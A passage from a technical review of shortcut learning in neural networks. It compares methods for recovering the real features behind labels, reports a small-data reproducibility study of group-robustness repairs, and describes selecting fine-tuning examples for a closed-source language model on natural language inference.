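| **Shape does not match** | 21.25% | 3.75% |

Two processes produce exactly this table. In the first, shape determines the label with 25% noise, and colour is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one half of the data and 90% in the other. In the second, colour determines the label with 15% noise, and shape is a shortcut that matches the label 80% of the time in one half and 70% in the other.

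Lin and colleagues built both datasets and reversed the shortcut at test time, so that it matched the label only 10% of the time. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) looks for features that predict the label equally well in different parts of the data, and here it knew which half each image came from. EIIL has to infer such parts from an early model's behaviour. Test accuracies, in per cent, were:

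| Method | Shape is the real feature | Colour is the real feature |
|---|---|---|
| ERM, given only the real feature | 72.1 | 85.0 |
| ERM | 14.5 | 80.1 |
| Learning from Failure | 21.2 | 74.2 |
| EIIL | 67.2 | 17.8 |
| IRM, given the two halves | 66.4 | 84.7 |

EIIL corrects the model in one dataset and ruins it in the other because it treats the feature that an early network prefers as the shortcut, and in both datasets that feature is colour. The general theorem shows that, for any such data, another process can produce the same distribution but with part of the supposed shortcut as a real feature.

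The usual reply is that methods based on early mistakes also assume that the network learns the misleading feature first. Lin and colleagues accept that such assumptions explain why these methods work on the benchmarks, but want researchers to state them. One could also argue that on Waterbirds, a preference for the feature that explains more of the data would pick the bird, which fits almost every label, over the background, which fits only 95%. But that preference is also an assumption, and in the example with the coloured digits it would pick colour every time.

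The other reply is to collect more information. Lin and colleagues' method, ZIN, uses extra data about each example, such as when or where it was collected, to look for parts of the data where the shortcut differs in strength. They derive conditions under which the method identifies the real features. A person can also inspect what a method has found, for example by looking at the examples on each branch of Garg and colleagues' tree-shaped network and judging what separates them.

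### Too few examples to choose a model

Delzer and Bender's April 2026 reproducibility study tested repair methods with very little data. Most of the datasets had 800 training images and 200 validation images, with eight training images and two validation images in each minority group. The study trained a ResNet-18, which is smaller than ResNet-50, from scratch.

The study ran the same repair methods with true group labels and with labels inferred by SpRAy, which clusters heat maps showing which parts of each image influenced a finished network's prediction. Because SpRAy uses a finished network, the study tests imperfect identification but not identification from early mistakes. The table gives worst-group accuracy, in per cent, for group DRO and for RR-ClArC, which penalises a network for responding to the shortcut.

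| Task and shortcut | Group DRO, true | Group DRO, inferred | RR-ClArC, true | RR-ClArC, inferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a square; background brightness, both classes biased | 50.3 | 49.0 | 53.6 | 75.2 |
| The same, one class biased | 58.8 | 56.0 | 81.0 | 73.8 |
| Smiling; a watermark | 4.8 | 40.8 | 32.6 | 12.6 |
| Cancer in tissue; the hospital's colour cast | 75.6 | 38.6 | 54.9 | 34.7 |
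| Maturity of ovarian follicles; their size | 66.7 | 59.3 | 66.7 | 45.8 |

Inferred labels usually gave worse results than the true labels. In the first row, the two differed for only about three of 1,000 images, but RR-ClArC's accuracy changed by 21.6 points. On the smiling task, only about 31% of the images that SpRAy placed in minority groups belonged there, but group DRO did much better with these labels than with the true ones.

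Delzer and Bender blame the validation sets. If a validation set has only two images from a minority group, accuracy on that group can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. A model that gets half of that group's images right has a one in four chance of getting both right, so a search over many settings will easily find a model that only looks robust. Differences between identifiers mean little under these conditions. The follicle data were larger and did not have this problem to the same degree.

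SpRAy also produced no usable labels for several datasets. On hair colour in CelebA, it often grouped photographs by background colour rather than gender. The background may well have been another shortcut in that small sample, but the experimenters had no labels to check this.

Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation, the most consistent method in the study, did not need group labels. It had the highest average accuracy across groups in six of nine settings. The method edits images to change the learner's prediction, and a teacher judges whether the true class has changed too. If it has not, the edit has exposed a shortcut, and the edited image is added to the training data with its original label. The teacher in the study was a network trained on balanced data, used in place of a human expert, so the method received the information that Lin and colleagues say the data lack.

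### Language models that allow changes only to the data

Companies that offer fine-tuning of closed-source models usually let customers supply training data but not change the loss or inspect the network during training. Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, tested what example selection can do under these limits. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini on 10,000 sentence pairs from SNLI, an older relative of MNLI, and then replaced up to 500 pairs per label with others chosen by different rules. Averages over five runs, in per cent, were:

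| Replacement examples | Difficult test sets | Easier test sets | Wrong labels among those checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.6 | 79.6 | 4 |
| Random | 59.5 | 79.2 | – |
| Misclassified by the fine-tuned model | 59.4 | 78.6 | 54 |
| Rated difficult by the model | 60.5 | 79.9 | 16 |
| Most uncertain predictions | 61.1 | 80.3 | 24 |

Adding the model's mistakes did not help, probably because many of them were mislabeled (last column). The authors checked 50 examples per rule by hand and disagreed with more than half of the labels in the misclassified set, although they note that such judgements can be subjective.

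The model's high accuracy can explain this. It got 92.5% of ordinary test pairs right, so it would misclassify about 750 of 10,000 new examples. If 4% of the labels are wrong and the model disagrees with all of them, 400 of those 750 mistakes, or 53%, come from wrong labels. A weaker model with 70% accuracy would make 3,000 mistakes, and the same 400 wrong labels would account for 13% of them. As models improve, a fully trained model's mistakes may become a worse source of minority examples, which is a reason to collect mistakes early in training or from a weaker model.

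Uncertainty worked better, as it did for Oh and colleagues on noisy image data. The gain of 1.5 points on difficult test sets was not statistically significant with five runs, but a gain was significant with 20 runs. Measuring uncertainty requires the model's output probabilities, which were available for GPT-4o-mini but not for the other two models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Command R.

None of these rules undid the damage from fine-tuning itself. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o-mini scored 64.8% on the difficult test sets, higher than any fine-tuned version in the table. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 76.9% to 65.9%.

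Stacey and colleagues argue that researchers should stop using models like BERT as the baseline for robustness, and name the InterpoLL paper among recent work that still does. DeBERTa-large, a stronger relative of BERT, scored 48.4% on the difficult sets after training on all 550,000 SNLI pairs, 11 points below GPT-4o-mini trained on 10,000. The criticism applies to InterpoLL's comparison of six identifiers, which used BERT-base as the learner. Korakakis and colleagues did not repeat that comparison on their larger models, which had up to 3 billion parameters. The closed-source study used larger models, but its researchers could not see the models' mistakes partway through training.
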